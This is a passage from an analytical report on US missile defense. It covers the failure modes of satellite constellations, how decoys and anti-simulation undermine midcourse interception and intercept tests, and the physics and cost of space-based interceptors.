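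US officials have since confirmed part of this account. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, said on December 5 that China had used a space-based payload for missile defense and had tried to mask it with a surface-to-air launch. Altman (2026) points out in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* that this leaves it unclear whether the ground-launched missile was the target or only cover. Trevithick (2026) writes in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan, in northern China, on October 31, but nobody has confirmed a connection. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington was not aware of any test, and Chinese state media have described Shiyan-33 as a scientific satellite.

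It is also unknown whether the projectile hit anything. Political Wire's *China Tested a Space-Based Weapon* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that China had used the weapon "to intercept" a missile, but Reuters could not establish the result. Two Reuters sources said the test left no dangerous debris. That doesn't rule out a hit, because most pieces of a missile that never reached orbit would soon fall back to Earth.

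Two sources told Reuters that US officials also see the weapon as a threat to American satellites. This is plausible because a satellite on a predictable orbit is an easier target than a missile in flight. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation noted that China would need thousands of orbiting interceptors to cover any place on Earth. It would need fewer to threaten particular satellites, because it could place a weapon in a nearby orbit in advance. But it would still need roughly one projectile for each satellite, so this is the sort of threat a large constellation handles best.

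### Failures that every satellite shares

The 0.4% in the earlier example assumes that the satellites fail independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single cause disables all of them. The chance of losing the track is then about 2.4%, most of it from the shared cause. Doubling the constellation, so that eight satellites can see the launch site, cuts the risk from independent failures to less than one in a million but leaves the 2% unchanged.

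A design fault is the most ordinary reason many satellites might fail together. The program has already had a mild case, when problems in the first 42 satellites stopped launches for nine months. L3Harris and Northrop Grumman are each building 14 of the first 28 tracking satellites, so a serious flaw in either company's design could disable half of them. The later order for 72 reduces this risk by splitting the work evenly among four companies. But different companies may still buy the same parts. GAO spoke to one supplier that makes infrared detectors for more than one of the tracking contractors.

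The satellites also share data links and ground stations. A tracking satellite can send its data directly to the ground or through other satellites, so losing one link need not stop the data from getting through. The data still has to reach a working ground station, and Iran's strikes on satellite dishes in Qatar showed how exposed that equipment can be. *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026), a summary of a series of expert talks, notes that missile defense in general depends on sensor networks and communication links as much as on interceptors.

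A nuclear explosion in low orbit would expose the whole constellation to trapped radiation, no matter how many satellites it had. The agency has its contractors adapt commercial spacecraft to save time. How much of this radiation those spacecraft could survive is not public.

Software errors are harder to notice because every satellite would appear to be working normally. Each satellite's onboard processor picks out bright spots that might be missiles. If it rejects an unusual exhaust plume as background, other satellites with the same software will probably reject it too, so adding more of them will not help much. Different viewing angles provide some protection, since an object that looks ambiguous from one side may be obvious from another. Separately written software would provide more protection. If the satellites send down only finished tracks, analysts on the ground cannot recover an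 object the processor has discarded.

### Hacking the constellation

A successful cyberattack could also affect many satellites, or everyone who relies on them. The best-known case occurred on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, when hackers disabled tens of thousands of ground modems that used Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. Western governments blamed Russia. The satellite was undamaged, but many customers could no longer use it.

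There is less evidence about military satellites. At the STARPWN exercise in Las Vegas in 2025, teams of hackers took control of a simulated government satellite, locked out its operators and changed what its payload was doing. *Golden Dome's cyber protection must be a design choice, not an afterthought* (Wilmer and Moore, 2026) treats this as a sign of how easily attackers could get into space systems. The exercise is weak evidence for that, because organizers of hacking contests normally build in weaknesses for contestants to find, and nothing public shows that the simulated satellite resembled those now in orbit. Wilmer also runs SIXGEN, a cybersecurity company that helped develop the exercise and works for the national security space sector.

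Wilmer and Moore's broader argument, that "redundancy is not the same as security", is stronger. They write that an attacker might prefer corrupting a system's timing or data to shutting it down. Three-dimensional tracking is especially sensitive to this, because small timing errors between two satellites can shift a missile's calculated position by hundreds of meters. Operators might mistake the errors for radiation damage or a badly calibrated sensor, and lose minutes they can't spare. Wilmer and Moore want hostile testing of the whole architecture during development, secure software updates, and authentication of the data that satellites send down about their own condition.

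### The case for continuing

The program's defenders have a good answer to several of these criticisms, because the low satellites will not work alone. The Pentagon also plans new warning satellites in medium and high orbits, and an explosion in low orbit would do much less harm to the highest ones. A fault in one company's low satellites would not affect the higher satellites unless they shared the faulty part. If the low satellites were lost, the United States would lose some tracking, because the higher ones would see dim gliders less well, but it would probably keep its basic warning of a launch.

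Short satellite lives can help too, because an agency that buys a new batch every two years can correct a mistake in the next one, whereas a large satellite may carry the same flaw for well over a decade. Sandhoo has described the 2026 pause as a deliberate shift from launching quickly to checking how the satellites perform in orbit, according to isstracker.pl's *Space Development Agency slows satellite launches to focus on on-orbit performance* (2026). The program is late mainly by the standard of its own ambitious schedule. It launched its first operational satellites about six years after the agency began work, while GAO found in 2025 that the average major weapon program took almost 12 years to deliver.

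Launches have sped up, at least for military satellites in general. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in December that the United States was launching more than 200 in three months, about half the number it launched in the whole previous decade, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026).

The case for frequent replacement holds only if the agency learns what is wrong with one batch before it commits to the next, and GAO's criticism of the contracts matters most for this reason. The Pentagon accepted five of GAO's six recommendations in full and the other in part. But six months after the audit, the agency ordered the 36 additional tracking satellites while the first 28 were still on the ground.

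## Decoys against the US ground-based midcourse defense

Satellites and radars can track every object a missile releases without showing which one is the warhead. An attacker can exploit this by adding decoys, which take up little of the missile's payload. Nearly everyone agrees that good decoys would defeat the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, but they disagree about how easily a country such as North Korea could make them.

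### Why light objects keep up with heavy ones

Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, but drag from the air slows an object at a rate of ρv²CA/(2m), where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, C a number that depends on its shape, A its frontal area and m its mass. A balloon with the size and shape of a warhead but a hundredth of its mass therefore slows down 100 times as fast at the same speed and altitude.

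Above the atmosphere, the air density ρ is practically zero, so mass doesn't affect an object's path, and a balloon and a warhead released together stay on almost the same path until they re-enter. The defender can avoid having to tell them apart only by hitting the missile during boost, before it releases anything, or by waiting for re-entry, when there is hardly any time left to intercept the warhead.

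### What the sensors can still measure

No sensor in the system measures an object's mass or detects nuclear material inside it, so the defense has to infer both from the object's appearance and movement.

A radar measures the strength of each object's echo and how the echo changes as the object turns. If it can separate echoes from points close together, it can also estimate the object's length. The smallest separation it can distinguish along the line of sight is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the radar's signal. A bandwidth of 1 gigahertz gives a limit of 15 centimeters, which divides a one-meter warhead into about seven slices. At 100 megahertz the limit is 1.5 meters, so the whole warhead appears as a single point. Radars that work at higher frequencies can usually use more bandwidth, which is one reason many experts prefer X-band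 radars for telling warheads from decoys.

An infrared sensor measures brightness, which depends on an object's temperature, size and surface. Software can estimate the temperature alone by comparing the brightness in two wavelength bands. Changes over time also help, because a heavy object warms and cools slowly, while a light one may change temperature noticeably when it moves from the Earth's shadow into sunlight. How an object spins or wobbles depends on how its mass is distributed.

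The kill vehicle would struggle to use most of this. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, shows that a warhead-sized object covers only a few of the sensor's 65,536 pixels from 16 kilometers away, about a second and a half before impact. By the time the kill vehicle can make out shapes, it is too late to change targets. Wright calculates that an advanced kill vehicle accelerating sideways at four times the acceleration of gravity would move only 20 meters in the last second, but the objects may be hundreds of meters or even kilometers apart.

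### Anti-simulation

A lookalike decoy works by matching the kill vehicle's stored data about the warhead. Anti-simulation instead disguises the warhead so that it does not match. The attacker can vary the appearance of every object, so that the warhead is just one odd object among many, or enclose the warhead, so that the sensors see only the enclosure and have to compare it with similar empty ones.

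Anti-simulation is probably easier than making convincing copies of a warhead. To make a copy, the attacker has to know how the warhead looks to each of the defender's sensors and reproduce that closely. Anti-simulation only requires that the warhead not stand out from the objects around it. If the defender can't rule out any of 21 objects, firing four interceptors at each takes 84, almost twice the American stock.

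A heavy warhead could still affect the temperature or motion of the enclosure disguising it, and good sensors might detect this if they observed it for long enough. The attacker could try to make the empty enclosures behave the same way. Whether the attacker or the defender would succeed depends on measurements that neither side publishes.

### Ten warheads among 200 decoys

Telling warheads from decoys is a classification problem, and even a classifier that seems excellent can do badly at it. Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and 20 decoys, and the software classifies each object correctly 95% of the time.

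| | Warheads | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 10 | 200 |
| Engaged, on average | 9.5 | 10 |
| Ignored, on average | 0.5 | 190 |

About half of the objects engaged are decoys, because decoys far outnumber warheads and so give the defense more chances to err. With a 5% chance of failing to engage each of the ten warheads, the defense fails to engage 0.5 warheads on average. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that it fails to engage at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

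Firing four interceptors at each of the 19.5 objects would take 78 interceptors. With 44, the defense could fire only about two at each. If each shot succeeded half the time, about three of the ten warheads would get through.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. Software that called every object a decoy would classify 200 of the 210 correctly, also 95%, but the defense would not fire at anything.

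With 99% accuracy, the defense would engage 9.9 warheads and only two decoys. The attacker could bring the number of decoys engaged back to ten by releasing 1,000 instead of 200, but ten missiles may not be able to carry that many, and a better decoy would be more practical.

Outcomes can also vary widely around these averages. If the 200 decoys are copies of one design, the software will tend to be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. An average of ten decoys engaged could mean that the defense engages none in 19 attacks out of 20 and all 200 in the other. Similarly, an average of half a warhead ignored could mean that the defense ignores all ten warheads in one attack out of 20.

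### Four shots at the wrong object

In October 2017 President Trump said that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile "97 percent of the time". Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, noted that the interceptors had hit their targets in only 9 of 18 tests. Firing four interceptors that each succeed half the time would give a 94% chance of at least one hit, but only if their failures are independent.

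The failures are not independent if the defense aims all four interceptors at the same wrong object. Let d be the chance that the defense chooses the right object and h the chance that one interceptor hits the object it is sent to. The chance that at least one of n shots destroys the warhead is then d × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ), which cannot exceed d. In each row of the table below, a single shot succeeds half the time.

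| Cause of failure | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shot fails independently | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Right object chosen 70% of the time, then 71% of shots hit | 50% | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| Right object chosen 50% of the time, then every shot hits | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, three of the four interceptors are wasted. Intercept tests with easy decoys can't show which row is most accurate, because the kill vehicle nearly always selects the correct target in such tests.

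Even the top row is less reassuring than it looks. Grego calculates that if the enemy sends five missiles, and the defense fires four interceptors at each with a 40 to 50% chance of success per shot, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is 28 to 50%. This assumes that interceptors fail independently and that decoys cause no problems.

Defenders who are unsure which object is the warhead can spread their shots. If four objects are equally likely to be the warhead, firing four shots at one of them destroys the warhead only 23% of the time, while firing one shot at each destroys it 50% of the time. This is the best argument for putting several kill vehicles on the planned Next Generation Interceptor. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon plans to deploy 21 of these interceptors, but that motor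 problems have delayed the program by 18 months.

### How hard is it to make decoys that work?

In April 2000 scientists brought together by the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Countermeasures*, still the most influential study of the subject. They examined three countermeasures in detail, including anti-simulation with balloons. They concluded that a country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead for it could deploy any of the three without much difficulty, and that each would defeat the defense the United States was planning.

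Uzi Rubin, who had run Israel's Arrow missile-defense program, wrote a critique that circulated informally that summer. Several members of the study group quoted it at length in their reply, *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"* (Dietz, Fetter and colleagues, 2000). Rubin's team had checked some of the report's main calculations and found them "entirely correct if somewhat conservative", but Rubin rejected its assumptions.

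Rubin objected mainly that the study set no upper limit on the attacker's skill. Rubin argued that it credited a poor country with the abilities of a superpower, although countermeasures are much harder to engineer than to think of. Dietz and colleagues answered that they had limited the attacker to the skill needed to build the missile and the warhead. They also relied on a 1999 estimate in which US intelligence expected new missile powers to have simple balloon decoys and several other countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

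Rubin also complained that the study let the attacker keep inventing while the defense stayed the same. Rubin argued that in practice, American engineers would learn about new countermeasures from spies or flight tests and improve the system to match. Dietz and colleagues thought the attacker had the advantage here, because the United States tests its defenses fairly openly over many years, while another country can develop balloons in secret.

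More than 25 years later, Rubin's second objection looks weak, because the American Physical Society panel found that the Missile Defense Agency had made little progress on discrimination. The objection about skill is harder to judge. North Korea has since tested nuclear weapons and ICBMs, and US intelligence thinks it has probably developed countermeasures. North Korea has also shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could create debris that looks like a warhead to radar. But it has not demonstrated countermeasures on a long-range missile. That fits Rubin's view that they are difficult, though North Korea could have tested balloons indoors undetected.

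The best evidence for Rubin's view comes from countries that built countermeasures. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* recounts these programs, and much of that history is failure. In a 1961 Soviet test, radar operators could tell the real missile from inflatable decoys and intercepted it, and another device did not open. The US Navy spent nearly three years on countermeasures for its Polaris missile that would not have worked against the Soviet defense, partly because Soviet radars could not detect the decoys. By 1978 the main American program had spent $1.9 billion, or about $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars. In 1969 the US Air Force concluded that the least risky way through a sophisticated defense was to send only real warheads.

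Britain had similar trouble with Chevaline, an upgrade that added decoys to its Polaris missiles to get them past the defenses around Moscow. The government kept the project secret until 1980, when its cost had reached about £1 billion, and the system entered service only in 1982. Stanley Orman, its chief engineer, recalled that the designers needed detailed knowledge of the Soviet defenses and their weak points. CSIS adds that a defender can update its discrimination software without telling anyone, so an attacker may never find out that its decoys have stopped working.

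This history shows that balloon decoys are harder to make than they may seem, but it probably overstates the difficulty for North Korea. The interceptors defending Moscow carried nuclear warheads, which could destroy several decoys at once, and some worked inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fail. American interceptors have to hit one object directly, in space. The United States and Britain also wanted confidence that their countermeasures would work. North Korea may settle for much less, because even a moderate chance that one warhead will get through could deter an American attack.

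Recent wars don't settle the question. CSIS points out that American-built defenses have shot down Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures in Ukraine. But Patriot, the main American system there, intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere. Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* notes that the missiles Iran fired at Israel in June 2025 carried few meaningful countermeasures, if any.

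### What the intercept tests have shown

In 1997 and 1998, before attempting any intercepts, the United States flew two kill vehicles past groups of objects to record how the objects looked. The kill vehicles could not tell some of them from the mock warhead. According to Wright's review, the later tests left those objects out and used decoys that were easy to distinguish from the warhead. The table is based on Wright's account of the 18 intercept tests through 2018.

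| Tests | Decoys | Appearance to the kill vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | One large balloon | About six times as bright as the warhead | Hit |
| 2000 (two) | One large balloon, which failed to inflate properly in the second test | Meant to be the same as in 1999 | Two failures |
| 2001 (two) | One slightly smaller balloon | Probably more than three times as bright | Two hits |
| March and October 2002 | One large balloon and two small ones | Large one about three times as bright, small ones half as bright or less | Two hits |
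| December 2002 to 2005 (three) | Not reached | Interceptor failed early | Three failures |
| 2006 and 2007 | None | | One glancing blow, one hit |
| 2008 | Planned, but failed to deploy | | Hit |
| 2010 (two) and 2013 | Planned | Interceptor or kill vehicle failed | Three failures |
| 2014 | Apparently two | Discrimination rated near the "minimum" level of difficulty | Hit |
| 2017 | Apparently one | Much dimmer than the warhead | Hit |

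The kill vehicle therefore hit the warhead in seven tests with working decoys. The tests were mainly meant to show that it could steer into a target at very high speed, and the hits are good evidence that it can. But they are weak evidence that it can tell a warhead from decoys, because engineers had programmed it in advance with how each object would look.

The organizers also made the task easier in other ways. In a 2001 test, they seem to have lined up the warhead, balloon and rocket stage along the kill vehicle's line of sight, so that it could keep all three in view until very late. In 2017 they spun the warhead to keep its signal steady, though a North Korean warhead might well tumble. The American Physical Society panel adds that in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background.

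The July 2000 test came closest, by accident, to a real test of discrimination. When the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly, General Ronald Kadish, who ran the program, said on camera that the decoy would not look as expected and that this "presents a problem for the system". The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster, so the test did not show how it would have responded to an object that did not match its data.

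The Missile Defense Agency has defended its tests. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then the agency's director, said that the 2017 test, the first against an ICBM-class target, replicated a threat that really worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Starting a test program with easy cases is also sensible, but the United States has tested the system for more than 25 years and still uses easy cases. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a public failure is embarrassing, so the agency has little incentive to make the tests harder.

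The interceptors hit their targets in both tests since 2018, one of which was the only test in which the defense fired two interceptors at the same target. In October 2025 an internal agency memo disputed the film *A House of Dynamite*, in which two interceptors miss a missile heading for the American Midwest. The memo said current interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade", according to a letter from Senator Markey's office that cites Bloomberg. In response, Grego (2025) noted in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* that there had been only three tests in the last decade.

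If the agency was counting from 2014, it had four hits in a row. An interceptor that works 55% of the time, the average over all 20 tests, would do that in about one of every 11 sets of four tests. The newer kill vehicles may well be more reliable than the old ones, but four tests are too few to show it, and even a perfect record against easy decoys would be very little evidence of how they would perform against hard ones.

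### What the official reviews recommended

Many of the system's best-known critics have worked together. Fetter and Wright both helped write the 2000 study. Fetter also helped write the American Physical Society report, and Grego co-chaired the society's panel while working for the Union of Concerned Scientists. CSIS complains that writing on countermeasures still relies overwhelmingly on the 2000 study. Counting each of these works as a separate confirmation would therefore be a mistake.

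But the government's own advisers reached similar conclusions about discrimination. The JASON group studied the problem in 2010 at the request of Congress, though the Missile Defense Agency took seven years to release even an unclassified summary. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the importance of reliable midcourse discrimination "cannot be overemphasized". In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council called discrimination the most formidable challenge in midcourse defense and said that no practical system could avoid it. The committee also rejected intercepting missiles earlier, in their boost phase, as impractical.

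The committee thought that attackers would struggle to trust countermeasures they had not tested extensively, and that the United States might observe such tests and learn how to defeat the countermeasures. It proposed rebuilding the system around several X-band radars along the likely paths of missiles from North Korea and Iran. These radars would observe the threat cloud at the same time as infrared and visible-light sensors, and for much longer than the minute or so that a kill vehicle has. The system would combine the data, keep sending updates to the kill vehicle, and check the result of one shot before firing the next.

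Using both radar and infrared sensors helps because a decoy has to fool both. Suppose each alone mistakes 20% of decoys for warheads. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of decoys fool both, so the defense would engage eight decoys out of 200 instead of 40. But one disguise can affect both radar and infrared, in which case the second sensor helps less. Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the defense miss more warheads. If each correctly recognizes 95% of warheads and their mistakes are again independent, both recognize only about 90%.

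Observing for longer reduces random measurement errors but not systematic ones. The average of 100 independent measurements is ten times as precise as a single measurement, which can reveal small differences between a warhead and a decoy. Longer observation can't distinguish them if they don't differ in anything the sensors measure.

The proposal was plausible, but the Pentagon never built the system, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The American Physical Society panel thinks the Pentagon judged starting again infeasible. The Pentagon instead refurbished the old interceptors and built one large radar in Alaska.

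### The Alaska radar and the latest evaluations

That radar, the Long-Range Discrimination Radar, gives less detail than the X-band radars the committee wanted. On June 23, 2025, it tracked a live target representing an ICBM for the first time. *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* (Hair, 2025), the Missile Defense Agency's account, reports that an aircraft launched the target over the northern Pacific and the target flew more than 2,000 kilometers. The radar passed its data on for a simulated interception.

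The test showed that the radar can track and report a target, but it did not publicly show that the radar can tell a warhead from a decoy. Hair does not mention decoys. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, describes what the radar tracked as a "missile complex", so there may have been more than one object.

DOT&E's latest public evaluation, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, covers fiscal 2025 and lists no live intercept test of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense that year. It concludes that the system has demonstrated that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures" if all of its sensors are available. This is more favorable than some critics' claim that the system doesn't work, but it applies only to a small, simple attack, and an enemy willing to start a nuclear war would be unlikely to limit itself to one.

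DOT&E also thinks adversaries are developing missiles faster than the Pentagon is developing targets and computer models to represent them. The models matter because there are few flight tests. In fiscal 2024 the Missile Defense Agency stopped funding a detailed digital simulation of the whole system, which DOT&E considers necessary to fully assess the system's effectiveness.

A different American system, the ship-launched Standard Missile-3, has had a somewhat better result. In fiscal 2024 it picked out and destroyed a medium-range target that used countermeasures, according to DOT&E. This suggests that discrimination in space is possible in some conditions. The public summary does not describe the countermeasures, so it is hard to tell how well the missile would work against an enemy's own designs.

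Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, repeated the American Physical Society panel's pessimistic forecast in October. Both led the panel, so this is not new evidence. They add that a single missile launched by accident from Russia, China or North Korea could carry five to ten warheads. If so, even the smallest attack the system is meant to stop could use up all 44 interceptors, since firing four at each object would cover only ten warheads and one decoy.

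### Machine learning and unfamiliar decoys

Machine learning could in principle find differences between warheads and decoys that engineers have not thought of. University researchers have published many classifiers to do this, some of which use the small changes in radar frequency that an object's spin and wobble produce. The researchers usually have to train their software on simulated echoes or laboratory measurements of scale models, because governments keep recordings of real warheads and decoys secret.

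High accuracy in such a study may not carry over to an attack. Researchers commonly split one collection of recordings at random into training and test sets, so the same kinds of decoy appear in both. A more useful test leaves every recording of one kind of decoy out of training, then checks whether the software can tell that kind from a warhead. If the software scores 95% on familiar decoys and 60% on the excluded kind, the 60% better predicts its performance against an enemy's secret design. Even that may be too optimistic, since the enemy would choose its decoys to be unfamiliar.

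The Missile Defense Agency has paid for research on machine learning for discrimination, but software trained on the agency's models of foreign missiles would inherit any errors in those models. DOT&E recommends "parametric" threats, models whose features testers can vary systematically. Testers could use them to find out how much a decoy has to differ from the training data before the software fails. In spring 2025 the Space Force used simulations to test an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification on the older early-warning radar in Alaska. DOT&E's public evaluation gives neither the results nor the software's method.

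Engineers can also design software to label an object "unknown" when it resembles nothing in the training data. That is safer than a confident mistake, but the defense still has to decide whether to fire. It may miss a disguised warhead if it ignores unknown objects, but if it engages them all, the attacker can use up its interceptors by making every object unfamiliar.

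## Space-based interceptors and how salvos and faster missiles overload them

Space-based interceptors are meant to avoid the decoy problem by destroying a missile during its boost phase, before it releases anything. That phase is short, and interceptors on land, ships or aircraft usually cannot get close enough to reach a missile over Russia or China in time. The Golden Dome order therefore calls for interceptor satellites, which carry a rocket booster and a kill vehicle and can fly directly over enemy territory.

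Space-based interceptors must orbit only a few hundred kilometers up to be close enough to reach a missile. At that height they circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, and each passes out of reach of a launch site within a few minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are out of reach. The absentee ratio is the number that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a launch. Estimates for modern missiles range from under 100 to several thousand, and much of the argument over space-based interceptors is about which figure is realistic.

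### How many interceptors it takes

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a September report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimates how many interceptors the United States would need against several kinds of attack. It uses a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

It starts with an interceptor's reach, the distance it can fly before the missile's engines stop. The interceptor cannot leave at once, because the defense has to detect the launch, work out where the missile is going, choose an interceptor and send the order. The release time is the time from the missile's launch to the firing of the interceptor. So:

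reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time) + radius of the launch area

The radius matters only when the missiles are spread over a large area, because an interceptor too far away to reach the center may still reach missiles near the edge.

Each interceptor can protect a circle with an area of π × reach². The interceptors are spread over a band of the Earth that runs from the northernmost latitude they must cover to the same latitude in the south, and the area of that band is 4π × (Earth's radius)² × sin(latitude). Dividing the band by the circle gives the absentee ratio. Multiplying by n, the number of missiles launched together, gives the size of the constellation:

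interceptors needed = n × 4 × (Earth's radius)² × sin(latitude) ÷ reach²

In their North Korean case, Lair and colleagues assume four missiles, the number they think one suspected missile base could house. The launch pads lie within 0.15 kilometers of each other's center, and North Korea's northern edge is at 42.9 degrees north. With a burn time of 100 seconds, a release time of 30 seconds and an interceptor speed of 4 kilometers per second, the reach is 4 × (100 − 30), or 280 kilometers. With an Earth radius of 6,378 kilometers, the absentee ratio is about 1,410, so stopping four missiles takes about 5,600 interceptors.

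Lair and colleagues chose a burn time of 100 seconds to show how much burn time matters, but North Korea is not known to have a missile that burns out that quickly. If the missiles burn for 190 seconds instead, the reach is 640 kilometers and the number of interceptors falls to about 1,100.

Clouds may hide a solid-fuel missile from a warning satellite until it has climbed to about 7 kilometers, some 30 seconds after launch, and the defense then needs about 15 seconds to estimate its course. A 2003 American Physical Society study therefore used a release time of 45 seconds, which leaves no time to decide whether to fire. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, also considers a release time of 75 seconds, which allows 30 seconds for that decision. The table applies the formula to the four North Korean missiles at both release times.

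| Release time | Interceptors needed, 100-second burn | Interceptors needed, 190-second burn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3,800 | 900 |
| 30 seconds | 5,600 | 1,100 |
| 45 seconds | 9,100 | 1,300 |
| 75 seconds | 44,000 | 2,100 |

In the formula, the number of interceptors needed is most sensitive to burn time, which the attacker controls. In the case that takes 5,600 interceptors, shortening the missile's burn from 100 seconds to 90 raises the number to about 7,700. Even if the defender then made the interceptors 10% faster and fired them 10% sooner, it would still need about 5,800. Release time doesn't shrink when burn time does, so every second the attacker saves comes out of the interceptors' flight, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of their reach.

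The formula is only a first approximation, and most of its simplifications favor the defense. It assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly, that they all work, and that only one is fired at each missile. It also gives the average number of interceptors within reach, while a real constellation has gaps and overlaps. In one layout that Wright tested, 2,000 interceptors in near-polar orbits leave no gaps above 25 degrees of latitude if each can reach 500 kilometers. Under the formula, about 650 would be enough for the whole globe. However, the average somewhat understates how well a constellation tailored to North Korea would cover it, because satellites spend more time near the northern and southern limits of their orbits.

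The defense also can't use the full burn time, because it has to hit the missile some seconds before the engines stop. Wright calculates that a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers would still fly about 8,000 kilometers if it lost its last four seconds of thrust, far enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. Protecting Alaska would mean stopping the engines about 12 seconds early. Even then, the warhead would probably survive and could explode wherever it comes down.

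### Why faster interceptors don't solve the problem

A faster interceptor could make up for lost time, but it would be much heavier. A rocket has to carry the propellant it will burn later, so its mass grows exponentially with the speed it must reach.

Wright estimates that a kill vehicle would weigh about 30 kilograms empty and 95 kilograms with the propellant and tanks it needs to chase an accelerating missile that may be dodging. The interceptor also needs a booster and a "lifejacket", which supplies power and protects the interceptor until it fires. Lair and colleagues used Wright's method to compare three speeds, again for four North Korean missiles with a 100-second burn and a 30-second release time.

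| Interceptor speed | Mass of each satellite | Interceptors needed | Cost to build and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 715 kg | 5,646 | $24 billion |
| 6 km/s | 1,835 kg | 2,510 | $23 billion |
| 8 km/s | 5,420 kg | 1,413 | $34 billion |

Doubling the interceptors' speed cuts the number of satellites to a quarter but makes each one more than seven times as heavy. If an enemy shortened its missiles' burn time from 190 to 100 seconds, a defender with the same number of satellites would need interceptors that fly at about 9.1 kilometers per second instead of 4. Wright estimates that a satellite designed for that interceptor speed would weigh 10,900 kilograms.

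The most detailed public proposal for such a system is Brilliant Swarms, from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. In March 2025 the firm described about 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each, at a cost of $25 billion. It says they would coordinate using AI and stop a missile "before warheads deploy". Wright found them far too light. Even with 2,000 interceptors spread evenly, each satellite would have to weigh about 855 kilograms if the defense fired at 45 seconds, or 2,490 kilograms if it fired at 75. AI does little to help, because software cannot track a missile before the satellites detect it.

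Wright's result depends heavily on the kill vehicle's 30-kilogram mass, because the rest of the satellite scales with it. Engineers might well build a lighter one, but cutting the satellite from 855 kilograms to 80 would require an empty kill vehicle of less than 3 kilograms, and Wright puts the sensors alone at 6.6. The firm has said that some details may change, so a heavier version might work better, but it would lose much of its price advantage.

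Wright also considered a satellite of 240 kilograms, three times the heaviest in the proposal. Two thousand of them, spread evenly, would cover less than a quarter of the sky at 45 degrees of latitude, and closing the gaps would take about 14,000. Wright argues that partial coverage would in practice give no protection, because anyone who can build a long-range missile can also track the satellites and launch through a gap. The satellites in each orbit would pass about a minute apart, so an attacker would not have to wait long for a gap.

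### Canavan and Teller against Garwin

Physicists had much the same argument in 1990 over Brilliant Pebbles, a system that grew out of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. That April, Canavan and Teller wrote in *Nature* that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that countering one more Soviet missile would cost less than building that missile. They proposed a trial constellation of 100 interceptors for $1 billion.

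Their calculation, as Lair and colleagues describe it, gave the interceptors about 600 seconds to reach an SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. It assumed that each interceptor weighed 40 kilograms and flew at 6 kilometers per second. With a release time of 30 seconds, such an interceptor can reach targets up to 3,420 kilometers away, and the absentee ratio for launch sites as far north as Russia's is only about 11.

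Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, replied in the same journal. He accepted the 40-kilogram figure but disputed the 600-second burn time. The Soviet Union's mobile Topol missile burned out in about 180 seconds, and Garwin argued that a single-warhead missile could burn out in 100 seconds if its builders made it about 5% heavier. With a 100-second burn and everything else unchanged, the absentee ratio rises from 11 to about 760.

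Lair and colleagues checked both burn times against documents for space rockets that Russia later built from the same missiles. The SS-18's engines burn for 245 to 264 seconds. The 600-second figure also included the time the missile took to release its ten warheads, so an interceptor that arrived at 595 seconds would have been too late to stop nine of them. The Topol's motors burn for 186 seconds, very close to Garwin's figure.

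Garwin was therefore right about the missiles that already existed. The prediction of 100-second missiles is harder to assess. The published burn times for today's ICBMs are still well above 100 seconds, 36 years later, but other countries have had little reason to build faster-burning missiles because the United States canceled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. The long burn times may therefore not mean that such missiles are harder to build than Garwin thought.

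### What an attacker could do, and at what price

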